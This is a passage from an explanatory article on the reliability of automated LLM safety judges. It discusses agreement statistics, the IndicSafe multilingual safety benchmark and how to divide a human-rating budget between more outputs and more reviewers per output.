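Some of the low alphas reflect rare labels, as with refusals of requests for advice. Alpha for safety is low because Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields, while the other five judges mostly passed it. If five judges labeled everything safe and one labeled everything unsafe, they would agree on 67% of pairs and alpha would be about −0.20. The actual figures are close to these.

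When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded the responses without changing their meaning, Haiku's safety verdicts agreed with its earlier ones more closely than any other judge's did, with an alpha of 0.65. Haiku seems to have quite consistently applied a different policy from the other judges. In a panel of six, the others would outvote it, which would be the wrong result for a company whose rules forbid personal financial advice. Putting that rule in every judge's instructions would be a better first step than adding a seventh judge.

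The study had no human reference labels, so it can't show which judges were right. All the responses came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the judges. A closer look at another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that it was better at noticing appropriate content than at noticing that something was missing. In one case it passed an English response that had no warning but marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking one. A company's validation set should therefore include plenty of outputs whose only fault is an omission, such as a missing deadline or a missing warning about alcohol.

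Automated judges can also give different verdicts on the same output, a problem that *Rating Roulette* measures across several text-generation tasks. The company should run the judge on the same outputs more than once before comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers. If 10% of its verdicts change between runs, a two-point difference between judges is weak evidence that one is better.

### Weighted agreement in IndicSafe

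*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) collected 60,000 replies from ten models to prompts in 12 South Asian languages. As the judge, GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then checked 3,000 of the replies. Weighting raised kappa between the judge and the annotators from 0.64 to 0.67.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri calculated the weighted figure by ordering the labels from unsafe through ambiguous and refusal to safe, though they note that the labels aren't strictly ordinal. They conclude from the increase that many of the differences were borderline cases, but an increase of 0.03 is weak evidence for this. When 91% of A and B's disagreements were one step apart, linear weights raised their kappa by 0.16. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the effect of weighting also depends on how common each label is, but if most disagreements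 were one step apart, weighting would normally raise kappa by more than 0.03.

Some of the disagreements between adjacent labels may come from overlapping definitions. Under the annotators' guidelines, a safe reply can include "a clear and appropriate refusal", but refusal is also a separate label. A polite refusal to describe a violent method fits both. The two labels are adjacent in the chosen order, so weighted kappa counts a disagreement between them as minor. Letting annotators mark both labels would show how much of the disagreement the overlap causes.

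The treatment of the ambiguous label also changes the comparison between models, much as it did for X and Y.

| Model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Unsafe or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6% | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Llama 4 | 5.3% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Command A | 12.9% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.7% | 4.7% | 25.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks safer than Llama 4 if only unsafe replies count, but less safe if ambiguous replies count too. The order of Command A and GPT-4o Mini also reverses. Other comparisons come out the same either way. For example, Grok-3 had 1% unsafe replies and 3% ambiguous ones, while Qwen 1.5 had 50% and 30%. No plausible amount of disagreement with the annotators would eliminate a difference that large. But a judge with a kappa of 0.64 could easily be wrong about a difference of two or three percentage points.

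### Human agreement as a ceiling

The IndicSafe annotators reached an agreement of 0.67 with one another, slightly above the judge's 0.64 with them. A judge can agree with annotators more than they agree among themselves, so this small gap does not show that the judge is almost as good as it could be.

In the earlier case, three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of outputs, but a judge that is always right would match each of them on 80% and their majority on 89.6%. So if human disagreement comes from slips, a good judge should agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other, and a company that accepted 68% agreement would be accepting a poor judge.

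The judge can also agree closely with people because it has learned a mistake they share, like the one about warfarin, or a standard that has drifted.

Raters with the same agreement rate can make very different errors. Reviewer B matches A on 154 of the 200 outputs, or 77%. A judge could match A on the same number by calling all of A's 20 suspect and 14 blocked outputs cautious and confusing helpful with cautious on 12 others. But B would deliver eight of the 34 outputs that A would hold back, while the judge would deliver all of them.

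A fairer comparison gives the judge and a human reviewer the same target. The company can set aside one reviewer's grades, take the majority grade of the others, and measure how often the judge and that reviewer each match it. It can repeat this for every reviewer and separately count the errors that would let a harmful output through. The judge gets an unfair advantage if its agreement with a majority label is compared with the agreement between two individual reviewers. In BabelSafe, the same dataset labels matched the majority label ten percentage points more often than they matched individual reviewers' labels.

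None of this helps much when people disagree about values, such as whether every health answer needs a disclaimer. The company then has to test the judge against its chosen policy instead of the reviewers' votes.

### More outputs or more reviewers

A company with money for 1,000 human grades could have one reviewer grade each of 1,000 outputs, or ten reviewers grade each of 100. Published advice conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per item than with two ratings on half as many items, and recommends spending the budget on more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more reproducible results for the same budget.

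The first of these compared only one rating with two, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They may also differ because the best way to divide votes among outputs depends on what the company wants to estimate. For the average share of blocked votes, it is better to spread the votes over more outputs. Suppose reviewers unanimously block 30% of model Y's outputs and unanimously allow the rest. With one vote on each of 1,000 outputs, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.4 percentage points. With ten votes on each of 100 outputs, it is about 4.6, because the other nine votes on each output always match the first.

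Labeling more outputs can't make up for having too few reviewers per output when estimating the share of outputs that most reviewers would block. With one vote per output, the estimate for model X would be about 40% even after a million outputs, although the true share is zero.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* uses a simulator to find a suitable balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item before anyone pays for the full set of grades. The simulator generates artificial ratings for two models, and the researchers test whether the difference between the models is statistically significant. They repeat this with different combinations of items and ratings per item, and with different measures of performance. The simulation accounts for chance in both the selection of items and the ratings each item receives, whereas most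 tests of AI systems account only for chance in the selection of items. The study applies the method to seven real datasets.

That still treats each rating as independent. A strict reviewer is strict on hundreds of outputs, so grading more outputs doesn't average out that reviewer's error. If reviewers' personal blocking rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a fixed panel of four will typically be off by 5 points and a panel of 25 by 2 points. If the same panel grades both models, much of this error drops out of the comparison, unless some reviewers are strict only about the kind of output that one model produces.

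*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added this kind of consistent behaviour to its simulations. On the DICES safety conversations, the best number of reviewers per item rose from 40 to 100 when the study scored models by mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between two sets of ratings). On a toxicity dataset, it rose from 9 to 20. The study also found that ignoring reviewers' behaviour across items makes differences between models look more statistically significant than they are.

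These numbers don't mean that every output needs 20 or 100 reviewers. If only 10% of reviewers would block an output, a majority vote of three reviewers will wrongly block it about 3% of the time. If 40% would block it, a majority vote of nine will wrongly block it 27% of the time, and getting that below 10% takes about 40 reviewers. Paying for more than ten reviewers is therefore worthwhile mainly when opinion is close to evenly split and the company needs to know which side is larger, or when it wants to compare the whole distribution of votes.

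The example company could start with three reviewers per output and add more only where the first three disagree about delivery. For A and B's 200 outputs, that would probably mean extra grades for at most a few dozen outputs. The company should set the rule for adding reviewers in advance, because otherwise someone could keep adding reviewers to an output until the majority gave the grade they wanted.
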